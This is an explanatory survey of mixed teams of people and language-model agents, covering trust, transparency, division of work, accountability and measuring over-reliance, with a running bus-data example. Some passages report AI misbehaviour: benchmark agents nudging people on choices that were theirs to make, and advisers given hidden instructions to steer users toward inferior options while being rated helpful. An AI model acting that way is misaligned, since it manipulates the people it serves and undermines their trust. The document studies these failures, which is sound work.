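# Mixed teams of people and language-model agents: trust, transparency, training and evaluation

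## What a mixed team is and how it differs from a team of agents

In a mixed team, people and AI agents depend on one another's work to reach a shared goal. An agent here is a system built on a language model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools, editing files or sending messages. An all-agent team has no human members. Researchers also use the terms human-AI, human-agent and human-autonomy team. Much of their work predates language models and began with people and machines sharing a job in cockpits, control rooms and military units.

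Suppose two analysts at a city transport office have until Friday to report on whether bus delays fell last year. Priya knows the records, and Jonas will write the report and present it to the city council. They give an agent access to the records and a shared folder, where it cleans the data, writes and runs the code, draws the charts and posts a message when something is ready. On Tuesday night the agent deletes every row that has no arrival time. This is a routine cleaning step, but it also removes the cancelled buses, because they never arrived. The worst mornings of the winter vanish from the data, the average delay drops, and Jonas gets a clean-looking chart with a false headline.

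### The basic terms

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review written with military operations in mind, starts from a standard definition of a team as two or more members with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. This definition excludes equipment, such as a soldier's helmet and map, and people who each report separately to an officer and get separate orders back. By the same test, an agent that only answers Priya's questions about code syntax is equipment. The agent in the bus project is on a team with Priya and Jonas because Jonas needs its charts for his text and it needs Priya's knowledge to clean the data correctly. It shares their goal only in the sense that its instructions direct it to work on the same report. The National Academies committee warns against assuming that even this will hold once conditions change.

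A useful definition of interdependence comes from a robotics paper, *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014). It calls a party dependent when it lacks something it needs to do an activity competently, such as knowledge, skill or time. Interdependence is the set of relationships through which the parties manage these gaps. A dependency is hard if the joint work cannot go ahead properly without it, and soft if each party could manage alone but the work would be better with, for example, a warning or a progress report. Priya mentioning that one depot changed its recording system in March would be a soft contribution. The agent's need to know what a blank arrival time means was hard, but it looked soft because the code ran without the answer. *Coactive Design* also points out that each remedy creates new dependencies. A blind person who takes on a guide dog now has to control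 where the dog leads. Once the agent cleans the data, somebody has to check the cleaning, a job that did not exist when Priya did it herself.

Taskwork is the job itself, including its procedures and equipment. Teamwork is what the members must know and do to work together: who has which role, who needs what information, and when. An agent can be excellent at taskwork but poor at teamwork. Deleting the rows was taskwork, while telling Priya how many rows were gone and asking whether the blanks meant anything would have been teamwork.

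A shared mental model is a set of matching expectations among teammates about the task, the roles and what each member will do next. In the bus project, Priya expected the agent to ask about anything odd and Jonas expected Priya to have checked, but both were wrong. Teammates' expectations of one another have to fit together, though their knowledge can differ, since specialised roles exist to allow that.

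Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the agent when a mistake would matter. Reliance is what the person then does, such as delegating to the agent, accepting its work or not checking it. Over-reliance means accepting the agent's work when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the agent's reliability on the given task. Transparency covers what teammates can learn about the agent's identity, plans, actions, reasons and uncertainty.

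### Tool or teammate

People have long disagreed about whether software can be a teammate at all. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the dispute to two computing pioneers, J. C. R. Licklider, who imagined the computer as a colleague, and Douglas Engelbart, who aimed to augment human ability. The dispute continues in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays that appeared in a June 2026 journal issue.

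Part of the trouble is that the phrase combines three questions, which ten researchers separated in a paper at the BritCHI conference in November 2026. *Tool or Team-Mate?*, by their colleagues at the German research centre RC Trust, summarises the paper. The functional question is what the system does and how independently it does it. The experiential question is how people perceive and treat it. The normative question is what role it should have, and who remains accountable. For the bus project, the answers differ without contradicting each other. The agent chooses its own cleaning steps, so functionally it does a colleague's work. Jonas thanks it and feels awkward about querying it twice, so he experiences it partly as a colleague. It should still carry no responsibility for the headline. It is a mistake to infer one answer from another, as a manager does who reasons that the agent can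 sign off like an analyst because it does an analyst's work.

The best-known opponent of the word "teammate" is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. He doubts that designers can build a perfect teammate and expects them to mislead and disappoint users instead. He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances", names that make clear that the system serves the user. Oren Etzioni, also a computer scientist, objects in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team* that "partner" anthropomorphizes the system, because people have to consider a human partner's feelings but need only care about the software's answers. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* (2026), the psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson warns that the label could backfire because employees may feel that the organisation is devaluing them.

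The National Academies committee considered Shneiderman's argument and kept the word "teammate". It argued that as systems become more capable, they need more coordination with the people around them, and that research on teams explains how members coordinate, back each other up and adapt. In the committee's view, calling a system a teammate does not imply that it is human, equal to people or free of human control. Armed forces have long worked with dogs, birds and sea mammals without assuming any of those things about them. The committee shares some of Shneiderman's caution, since it calls human-like design features misleading, and it conceded in 2022 that AI systems fell well short of what an effective teammate must do.

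Others who like the word use it less carefully. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Human Collaboration to Human-Agent Collaboration*, want agents to resemble remote human colleagues so that decades of research on remote work can guide their design. The committee thought an animal was a better comparison than a person, because an agent's strengths and limits differ so much from a person's. Since then, agents that write fluent prose have made the human comparison more tempting, which is a reason to use it more carefully.

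The committee's reply answers the functional question but does much less for the other two. Calling the agent a teammate in a specification gives a designer a useful list of things to build, but a manager who introduces it to staff as their new teammate risks the reactions that Harris-Watson describes. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) criticises "teammate" for blurring the chain of accountability and "tool" for implying that nobody needs to reorganise the work around a system that acts unprompted.

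### Observability, predictability and directability

If the functional sense is the defensible one, we need to know what a machine must do to function as a team member. The first answers came from research on automation. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that many systems of people and machines perform adequately only because the people compensate for equipment that communicates poorly. They wanted automation designed from the start so that users can see what it is doing and will do next, and can redirect it. The problem was already well documented in aviation. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), by Klein, Woods and colleagues, recounts how highly automated flight decks left airline pilots wondering what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. The challenges it lists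 include mutual predictability and an agreement, often unspoken, to work together and to signal when one can no longer do so.

Johnson and colleagues then drew this work together for robots under three requirements:

- Observability: a member makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings, visible to the others.
- Predictability: a member's actions are regular enough for the others to plan around them.
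- Directability: members can direct one another's behaviour, by commands, suggestions or well-timed information.

All three apply in both directions. For example, Priya may be able to see the agent's code while the agent has no way of learning that Jonas moved the deadline to Thursday. Too much information can do as much harm as too little, so the designer aims to provide enough for the particular dependencies in the work. For the bus project, that might mean one message before any step that removes data and none about the font on the charts.

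The National Academies review applied these ideas to AI systems in general and particularly stressed directability, since an explanation helps little if the reader cannot change anything. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) restates the three requirements but notes that researchers disagree on whether meeting them makes AI a teammate.

Language-model agents strain predictability most. Klein and colleagues had noticed that a more adaptable machine may be less predictable. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. The first is about what the agent will do, because it chooses and revises its steps as it works. The second is about how reliable its output is, because fluent text can hide weak evidence. The third is about the agent itself, which may change between sessions when the supplier updates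 the model or somebody alters its instructions, tools or memory. The second kind also undermines observability. The message "I removed incomplete records" is a clear, visible and true statement about the bus data, but it would have reassured Jonas about something he should have questioned.

### What changes when a member is a person

None of this is unique to mixed teams. Groups of agents also split work into roles, combine partial results and fall into routines, which is why *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) calls them a partial analogue of human organisations. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) observes that their failures arise from interactions among agents, which makes them hard to diagnose. One agent cleaning the bus data and another writing the report could produce the same false headline. Adding people to the team changes what it takes to prevent,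 notice and recover from the error.

Nobody can copy or reset a person. After a bad Tuesday, Priya can restore the folder, change the instructions and run the agent again, or run five copies and compare the results, but Jonas will still remember what went wrong. If he found the missing buses himself, he may recheck every chart for months, including work that the agent does reliably, and restarting the agent won't fix this under-reliance. His expectations can also become outdated without his noticing if the supplier changes the model but keeps the name. All-agent teams have a similar problem, since instructions that suit one model may suit its successor badly, but an operator can delete the old notes and repeat the tests overnight.

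A mixed team can also inspect its agents more easily than its people. Priya can read a log of the agent's commands and messages, but there is no log of what Jonas noticed or understood. Klein and colleagues describe an army exercise in which a commander telephoned a staff member because the shared display could not show whether that person had seen a critical change. An agent that posts a warning in a busy channel faces the same transparency problem. It cannot see whether people have noticed the warning, and without some reply it has no basis for treating the warning as common knowledge. Between agents, software can at least confirm that a message arrived in full, though in both kinds of team the receiving agent may still not use it properly.

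People and agents also work at different speeds. The agent can run forty analyses while Jonas reads one, so either the agent waits or most of its work goes unread. Under a deadline, people let the work go unread, and they over-rely on the agent because they lack time to check it, whatever their attitude to AI. The delay also separates the work from its context. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) discusses this problem in projects that involve many sessions and several people and agents, where a saved file may no longer mean what it did when it was written. A note that made sense on Tuesday night can mislead a reader on Thursday. Agents also inherit stale files from one another and can process only so much text at once, but they can usually read a full record as fast as another agent writes it.

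People apply social expectations to AI teammates even where these fit imperfectly, according to *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, and workers may take the same monitoring by an AI system as helpful support or as supervision. One resulting problem is deference, which means adopting an agent's position because the agent holds it. A junior analyst, for example, may hesitate to contradict an agent's confident message that a senior colleague has already praised. Another problem concerns initiative, when an agent speaks or acts without being asked. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says agents should fit the team's differences in authority and its norms about when to interrupt and when to stay silent, and it warns that routing more work through AI may weaken the ties between the people. A team made up only of agents can also reach false agreement, because agents may repeat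 one another's errors, but rank, embarrassment and friendship are not at stake.

Jonas will form his opinion of the agent from perhaps five charts. He can learn little from five good charts about how it treats missing data, but people generalise. According to Klein and colleagues, people often use their own thinking as a guide to how a teammate thinks, which tends to work with other people and fail with machines. A human analyst who wrote such polished code would probably have known that cancelled buses leave blanks. Trust becomes poorly calibrated when it is earned on one task and spreads to another where the agent is weaker. In a team of agents, an agent may have equally few examples of its partner's work, but its developers can measure that partner over thousands of runs and set the amount of checking accordingly, without having to change anyone's mind.

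On Friday the council will question Jonas. The agent has no job, licence or reputation to lose. Partly for this reason, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* that people must keep the final decision in fields such as healthcare and aviation. A person is accountable for an all-agent team too, but is usually outside it. In a mixed team the accountable person is also a member, and sees much of the work only as the agent presents it. Loose language makes this problem worse. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that companies will escape blame by attributing failures to their "agent". Jonas needs a way to trace each figure back to the records and the power to hold the report back. Formal authority alone will not give him both. The National Academies review cites five conditions for meaningful human control that Boardman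 and Butcher set out for a NATO working group in 2019: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. If Jonas receives the finished file ten minutes before the meeting, he has only the first two.

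## Deciding whether to form a mixed team and who does what

The transport office could let Priya and Jonas write the bus report on their own, give the whole job to the agent, or form a mixed team. Suppose it tries all three on an earlier year's data and scores the reports out of 100. The people alone score 70, the agent alone 80 and the mixed team 75. The mixed team does better than the people alone, which researchers call augmentation. It does not achieve synergy, which requires doing better than both the people alone and the agent alone. A manager who compares the mixed team only with the people alone will conclude that the team works, although on this measure the agent alone wrote a better report.

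There can still be good reasons to keep people on the team. The score doesn't measure who can answer the council's questions, how much damage a rare but embarrassing error would do, or whether Priya will still know the records next year if she never opens them. But an office that keeps people for those reasons should give them work that fits. If Jonas is there to answer for the headline, he should spend his time tracing it back to the records. Rewriting paragraphs that the agent already writes better would lower the score again.

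### The record up to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, so the typical result was like the 75 in the example. Losses appeared in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two helped when the people were better at the task than the AI system and hurt when they were worse. A plausible reason is that someone who is worse at a task than the system is also bad at judging when to overrule it.

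These experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and in most of them the system offered a prediction or recommendation and a person made the final decision. Agents that edit shared files and send messages were not yet in ordinary use, so the averages describe work with earlier systems. The last pattern may matter more now, because adding a person lowered the score on tasks where AI outperformed people, and AI systems now outperform people on many more tasks.

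### An agent in place of a second person

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, ran an experiment closer to the bus project. They randomly paired 2,234 people in the United States with either another person or an agent. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, in a shared workspace with a chat panel. The agent could send messages, write and edit the text, and choose a stock picture or generate a new one. Every ten seconds the software prompted it to act or wait, so it could take the initiative. Only the person could submit an ad. The researchers did not tell participants until afterwards whether their partner was a person or an agent, but 94.5% of those with an agent had worked it out.

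The teams produced 11,024 ads. People with an agent submitted 50% more ads per person than people with a human partner. Human pairs still made more ads in total because they had two workers, with roughly 7.6 ads per pair against 5.8 for one person with an agent. On these figures, an office that replaced one of two colleagues with an agent would lose about a quarter of its output and save half of the staff time.

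A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales. Text from the teams with an agent scored about 0.32 points higher, and images about 0.14 points lower. Raters were equally likely to say they would click on either kind of ad. The ads made with an agent were also more alike, with wording closer to the average for their group. That similarity would be a real drawback for a campaign that needs twenty different ideas, but would hardly matter if it needs only a single good text.

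Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X in early 2025, where they appeared nearly five million times and drew 7,546 clicks. The two kinds of team did not differ significantly in click rate, cost per click or reading time. Ads with better-rated text got slightly more clicks, however, and the researchers calculate from this that the agent's advantage in text raised the click rate by about 1%. Since only 0.14% of views led to a click, this is one extra click in some 70,000 views.

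The experiment randomised only whether people worked with an agent or another person, so differences between the two groups, including in how people behaved, are effects of the partner. People with an agent sent 56% more messages, wrote more about the task and less about themselves, and made 73% fewer direct edits. They left 58% of the writing to their partner, against 50% in human pairs. But participants chose how much to delegate and how to talk, so the links between those habits and the quality of the ads are only correlations. Among people with an agent, those who delegated more produced fewer and more uniform ads, with better-rated text but no better images. Those who kept their messages to the task had better-rated ads.

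The abstract presents task-focused messages as the cause of these gains, but the analysis is correlational, as the limitations section acknowledges. People who are used to AI may write brisk instructions and also make good ads for other reasons. The link with productivity is also tiny. The published coefficients imply that someone who sent only task messages would make about half an ad more than someone who sent none.

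For the office's decision, the main gap is that the experiment tested neither people nor the agent working alone. A test needs an arm for every option it is meant to compare, so this one can show how an agent compares with a second person but cannot show augmentation or synergy. The technology is also old. The agent used the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with DALL-E 3 for pictures, in sessions held in October 2024. Ju and Aral expect image skills to improve, so the weakness in images is the result most likely to be out of date.

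In a companion paper, *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) examine whether the match between person and agent matters, using data from 1,258 people who worked with agents. The numbers and dates match the agent half of the advertising experiment, so this appears to be a further analysis of the same sessions and should not count as independent confirmation. The agents' instructions set each one high or low on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The participants filled in a short survey about their own traits.

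The three largest effects all came from bad matches. Ad quality fell by 0.39 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) when extraverted people worked with a conscientious agent, by 0.29 when conscientious people worked with an agreeable agent, and by 0.26 when neurotic people worked with a conscientious one. This is possibly because the agent pushed back slightly less and took direction slightly more in these pairings, as the chat logs show. The pairings had no reliable effect on how well people thought the teamwork had gone, so asking Priya whether she likes working with the agent would not reveal a bad match. These results come from one task and one old model, which is weak evidence for giving staff personality tests. A simpler precaution is to test the tone of an agent's instructions before settling on it, because a line that makes the agent more agreeable may also make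 it object less.

### AI for one person and for a pair

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) reports a field experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, each spent a day on real product problems from their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Every pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side. Expert judges then scored the proposals without knowing which condition each came from.

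| Condition | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| One person without AI | baseline |
| Pair without AI | 0.24 standard deviations higher |
| One person with AI | 0.37 higher |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 higher |

AI clearly augmented people who worked alone, and one person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. AI also widened the range of ideas people proposed. Technical staff working alone without AI leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI.

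Priya and Jonas are already a pair, though, and the evidence that AI helps pairs is weaker. Pairs with AI scored about 0.15 standard deviations above pairs without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). About 15% of pairs with AI wrote proposals that ranked in the top tenth, compared with 6% of individuals without AI, but the lead over pairs without AI was again not statistically significant.

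In one study, participants wrote five ideas and then picked one to develop. AI raised the average quality of the ideas, but groups that used it picked their own best idea only about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI. The better ideas more than made up for the worse choices. Still, a team could try using AI to produce options and having people rank them before asking the AI to evaluate them.

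Despite the title, the experiment tests AI assistance more than it tests an agent acting as a team member. The AI was a chat tool built on GPT-4, or GPT-4o in the July sessions, that responded when people prompted it. It had no part of the job to itself, and nobody waited for its work or had to tell it when plans changed. The experiment also had no AI-alone condition, so it can't show whether the gains included any synergy. The tool might have scored just as well alone, since in many proposals more than three-quarters of the sentences came from it almost word for word.

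### Splitting the task and comparing abilities

In both experiments, the differences were between parts of the job, such as text and images, or having ideas and choosing one. The office should therefore compare abilities on each part separately. Suppose the report in the earlier example, where the people score 70 and the agent 80, has two equally important parts. On calculating the delays, the people score 60 and the agent 95. On deciding what odd records mean, the people score 80 and the agent 65. The averages are still 70 and 80, but if each part goes to whoever does it better, the team could score 87.5, which would be synergy. That is 7.5 points more than the agent alone, and every misunderstanding reduces the gain. A team that scores 75 has lost 12.5 points, perhaps in a hand-off or because the weaker party overruled the stronger.

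This arithmetic is too favourable to the bus report, because the later parts depend on the earlier ones. If the agent has deleted the cancelled buses, the charts are useless even if they are drawn perfectly. Work like this should be split where someone can check an intermediate result before the next step builds on it. To get the scores, the office could give the agent three months of old records in which Priya already knows the problems, and see which of them the agent finds.

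The comparison should also cover how well each person can check the agent's work. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models a worker who weighs the effort of checking against its benefits. The model has tipping points where a slight difference in how reliably two workers catch errors leads one to keep checking and the other to delegate too much and check too little. Both act rationally given the effort checking takes them, but the employer doesn't bear that effort. The paper is theoretical and didn't study real workers. If it is roughly right, giving Priya and Jonas the same permissions could be a mistake, because only Priya would notice that a depot is missing.

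A checklist for the whole process comes from researchers at Utrecht and Delft. Yurrita, Dell’Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, offer 24 short rules, each addressed to the agent, the person working with it, the team's designer or the organisation. Several bear directly on dividing the work:

- Plan the team around what the organisation needs.
- Break the task down together.
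- Have teammates tell each other what they can and cannot do.
- Let people and agents share the initiative on tasks that depend on each other.
- Audit the team from time to time.

Yurrita and colleagues derived the rules from a workshop with 15 experts and from 481 recommendations in 93 papers. Studies of agents were scarce, so the papers covered people working with language models more generally. The researchers condensed this material into 27 rules, which they reduced to 24 after ten more experts tried them out.

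The researchers tested the rules only lightly. Five experts filled in a survey and five thought aloud, and the researchers discarded one survey because its answers got worse partway through. Each expert read about a mishap with an agent, imagined how the rules might have prevented it, and rated the rules for relevance and clarity. The experts found that the rules suited coding and legal work better than booking travel, where it was unclear who made up the team. No team worked under the rules, so nobody knows whether teams that follow them do better. The rules are useful as a list of questions to ask before the work starts.

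### Decision rights and hand-offs

Doing a piece of work and deciding about it are separate assignments. The agent can find every row without an arrival time in seconds, but whether to delete those rows is a question about buses, and Priya knows the answer. The office might divide the project like this:

| Part | Who does it | Who decides | Hand-off | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging the depots' files | Agent | Agent, within written rules | Row counts for each depot go to Priya | Priya |
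| Blank arrival times | Agent counts and groups them | Priya | Agent asks before deleting; without a reply, the rows stay | Priya |
| Average delay | Agent | Priya sets the definition | Code and result, plus ten journeys for Priya to check by hand | Priya |
| Charts | Agent | Jonas | Drafts by noon on Wednesday | Jonas |
| Headline and text | Jonas | Jonas | Priya compares the draft with the figures | Jonas |
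| Release to the council | Jonas | Jonas | Final file on Thursday | Jonas |

The hand-off column needs the most detail because agents often fail there. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents as coworkers in an organisation, sorts the checks that agents failed by cause. In 573 cases the agent waited past a known deadline, and in 450 it signed off hours early with work still coming in. In 274 it relied on logs, summaries or assumptions when it should have asked the person who knew, as happened with the cancelled buses. In another 108 it had worked out the answer or built the file but never sent it. Agents also nudged customers and employees on choices that those people should have made themselves. A usable hand-off therefore states who receives what, by when, and what happens if nobody replies.

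The division of work will need to change as the team learns. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for running teams of people and agents, treats every delegation as a decision the team can reverse. The team keeps a register of what it has delegated, with how much autonomy, why, and with what results so far. Taking a task back should carry no stigma, because otherwise pressure for productivity leads teams only to delegate more. The framework also has teams budget time for checking work and record how often they accept work that turns out to be wrong.

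The time available for checking limits how much the agent should produce. *Intelligent AI Delegation* asks how many agents one expert can reliably oversee before fatigue and errors become a problem. There is no general number, but the office can work out its own. If Priya needs twenty minutes to check a cleaned file and has two hours a day for checking, she can check six files a day.

A check needs the right evidence as well as enough time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they felt about equally confident on every task. So the plan should specify what evidence to collect. "Priya reviews the cleaning" is too vague. With the instruction "Priya compares the number of cancelled buses before and after", she would have caught the error on Wednesday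 morning.

### Who answers for the result

None of the 24 rules, in their short form, tells an organisation to name the person who answers for the agent's work. An experiment with managers suggests that this omission matters. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance and found that 23% worked in organisations that list AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. In the experiment that followed, 813 managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The researchers gave everyone the same documents but told some managers that an AI tool had drafted them, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

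Across all the managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Differences appeared only among managers whose organisations already had agents on the organisation chart. In that subgroup, managers who reviewed the work of the "AI employee" scored about 16% lower on finding errors than those who reviewed the work of the "tool". They placed 9 percentage points less of the responsibility on themselves and 8 points more on the AI system. They were also 22 points more likely to ask for a further review, even though unnecessary requests reduced their reward. Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, quotes Wiles describing this as "kicking it down the road".

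Some accounts of the study overstate its findings. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, explains that the effect was limited to the subgroup, but BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports 18% fewer errors found without mentioning this limit. Fortune (2026) also reports that the AI-employee group worried more about losing their jobs to AI. But in the March 2026 draft of the study, that worry was associated with how managers' own leaders talked about AI, and the label in the experiment had no effect on it.

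The subgroup result is tentative. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the subgroup, each version of the story reached only about 60 of them. The versions also differed in more than the label. In the story, the managers had recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. That fictional track record may explain some of the lighter checking. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI could explain the pattern, but none of these factors reproduced it.

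The remedy takes so little effort that this evidence is enough to justify adopting it. Wiles told Dunham, and her co-author Matthew Kropp told Fortune, that every agent should have a human owner who is responsible when it does something wrong. The paper adds that organisations need review standards so that people don't ask for a second opinion instead of reading the document.

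## Measuring whether people rely on the agent when they should

The office has made Priya responsible for the cleaned data, but it still doesn't know whether she will catch the agent's mistakes or spend Wednesday redoing work that was already correct. Her answer to a question about how much she trusts the agent would be a poor guide to what she does with the next file, although asking her would be the easiest way to check.

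### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is a property of the agent. It depends on how often and how badly the agent goes wrong on a particular task. Trust is Priya's attitude towards the agent, and reliance is her behaviour. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) point out in *Plan-Then-Execute* that attitude and behaviour are related but can diverge. Someone who trusts a system may still use their own judgment, for example because they will have to answer for the result.

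People can also rely on an agent they distrust. A designer in Ma, Koedinger and colleagues' *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) had the lowest trust score of 20 participants but still delegated the work, because she did not know how to do it herself. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it", she said. "But I need to." Her heavy reliance would have shown up in a log of her session but not in a trust questionnaire.

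Satisfaction surveys have the same weakness. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues. In it, 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option. These advisers multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight, yet 76% to 87% of participants called them helpful.

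### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Measuring reliance takes a set of items with known answers and a record of what the person did with each one:

- Over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all the agent's wrong answers.
- Under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ all the agent's right answers.

Suppose Priya reviews the agent's decisions on 100 odd records, and the agent is right on 80 of them.

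| | She accepts | She rejects | Her own answer on the rejected items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent right (80) | 74 | 6 | all 6 wrong |
| Agent wrong (20) | 14 | 6 | 4 right, 2 wrong |

Her over-reliance is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%. Her under-reliance is 6 ÷ 80, or 7.5%. The final file has 74 + 4 = 78 right answers, two fewer than the agent alone would have produced.

The team's score is the agent's score, plus the errors the person corrects, minus the right answers the person spoils, or 80 + 4 − 6 = 78. An under-reliance of 7.5% can do more damage than it appears to because it applies to four times as many items as the 70% does. The loss also gets harder to make up as agents improve. If the agent were right on 95 records and Priya still spoiled 7.5% of its right answers, she would lose about seven and have only five errors to correct.

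She could beat the agent's score in two ways. If she rejected 12 of the 20 wrong answers instead of six, and still corrected two-thirds of them, the team would score 82. Or she could send the 12 records she doubted to the depots instead of typing in her own answers. If the depots gave the correct answers, the team would score 86.

The overall acceptance rate doesn't show any of this. Priya accepted 88 answers from an agent that was right 80% of the time, which looks like well-judged trust. A colleague could also accept 88, including all 80 right answers and only eight wrong ones, and then correct eight of the 12 he rejected. He would end up with 88 right answers, ten more than Priya, though both might give the same rating on a trust scale.

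Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. With only 20 wrong answers in the test, a measured over-reliance of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 88%. The office can't test Priya on old records whose problems she already knows, so somebody else has to plant the errors.

He and colleagues use a wider definition. It also counts people as over-relying when they follow a system that does worse than they would alone, and as under-relying when they ignore one that does better. Applying this definition requires knowing what the person would have answered alone, which few workplaces record.

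### What formal work on calibration adds

Calibration has a stricter meaning in statistics than in everyday talk about trust. A forecaster is calibrated if, across a group of cases, the stated confidence matches how often the forecasts come true. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) stress in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that whether a forecaster counts as calibrated depends on how finely the cases are grouped.

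Suppose that 75 of the 100 odd records come from ordinary weeks, and the agent gets 72 of them right. The other 25 come from the snowy weeks of January, and it gets eight of those right. If the agent reports 80% confidence on every record, it is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but that doesn't help Priya decide which records to open. If it reported 96% for ordinary weeks and 32% for January, it would also be calibrated, and she could spend all her time on January. If she got 20 of those 25 right herself, the team would get 92 of the 100 right.

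Likewise, trusting the agent "about 80%" is correct on average but does not help her tell which records the agent got right.

Nalisnick and colleagues then ask what happens to calibration when a formula merges the person's answer with the machine's, or when software decides which of them should handle each case. They prove that the common methods of merging preserve information about how certain the machine is but lose information about how certain the person is, because the formula receives only the person's answer. Priya, for example, types "cancelled" whether she is 95% sure that a blank means a cancelled bus or only 55% sure.

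Routing avoids this loss. The best rule sends a case to the person whenever the person's chance of being right exceeds the machine's confidence in its own best answer. But applying this rule requires detailed information about where each of them is better, and the more expert the person is, the more detail is needed. Where the person relies on information that the system cannot observe, no amount of data fully solves the problem. For example, if a depot manager told Priya over the phone about a broken sensor, software with access only to the records could not identify the affected rows as ones that should go to her.

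The same gap may explain why, in earlier user studies that the paper reviews, better-calibrated confidence scores did not reliably lead to better decisions. A score that is right on average for everyone can be wrong for the cases a particular person knows more about. The proofs cover choices among fixed labels, so they apply better to sorting blank records than to writing a report.

### Experiments on tasks with right answers

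A study by He and colleagues tested whether people judge an agent more accurately when they take part in its work. It involved 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, including paying off a credit card, booking a flight and planning a trip to Japan. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each step, do both, or do neither.

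For each task, the researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to produce the correct outcome. The researchers counted trust in a plan as calibrated only if experts had given the plan full marks, and distrust as calibrated only if they had not. These answers are still stated opinions, but the researchers could score them against the truth.

People who took part in the agent's work improved it by repairing flawed plans and correcting wrong steps, but their trust was no better calibrated. He and colleagues suspect that the plans looked plausible enough to mislead even the people editing them. Involvement also demanded a lot of mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions and, on some tasks, made the plan worse.

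The experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from the effect of plan quality, because all three high-risk tasks came with flawed plans and all three low-risk tasks with correct ones. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, so its error rates don't represent those of current agents. Current agents make fewer obvious mistakes, so the mistakes that remain are harder to spot.

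Ma and colleagues studied a mistake of that sort among 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at one large technology company. All used GitHub Copilot in agent mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, a task the company had set for applicants for data science jobs. Participants could read in the brief that the data did not record whether anyone had left. They therefore needed a stand-in for leaving.

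Given a single prompt, the agent builds this stand-in label from the same columns it then uses to make predictions. The model's accuracy of 90% or more is therefore meaningless, because the model is only recovering the rule that defined the label. Data scientists call this error label leakage. Fifteen participants ended up with a trained model, and 11 of the 15 models had the leak. None of those 11 participants noticed, although four of them counted as experts in the study.

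People who reported more trust before the session tended to be more confident in the output afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match) and more satisfied (0.53). Trust had no significant correlation with how complete or valid the work was. With 20 people, a correlation had to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link, but it found no evidence that more trusting users get better work.

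People's own accounts of how they delegate were also unreliable. Participants rated on a five-point scale how involved they stay when they work with an agent, and two researchers rated their actual involvement from the recordings. Seven of the 12 novices claimed more involvement than the researchers saw, and none claimed less. Some of the gap may arise because people rated their usual work but were observed on an unfamiliar task. The researchers' ratings were more informative. People they rated as more involved understood their results better (a correlation of 0.73) and finished less of the task (−0.59). Two designers handed in complete notebooks but scored zero on questions about how their own model worked.

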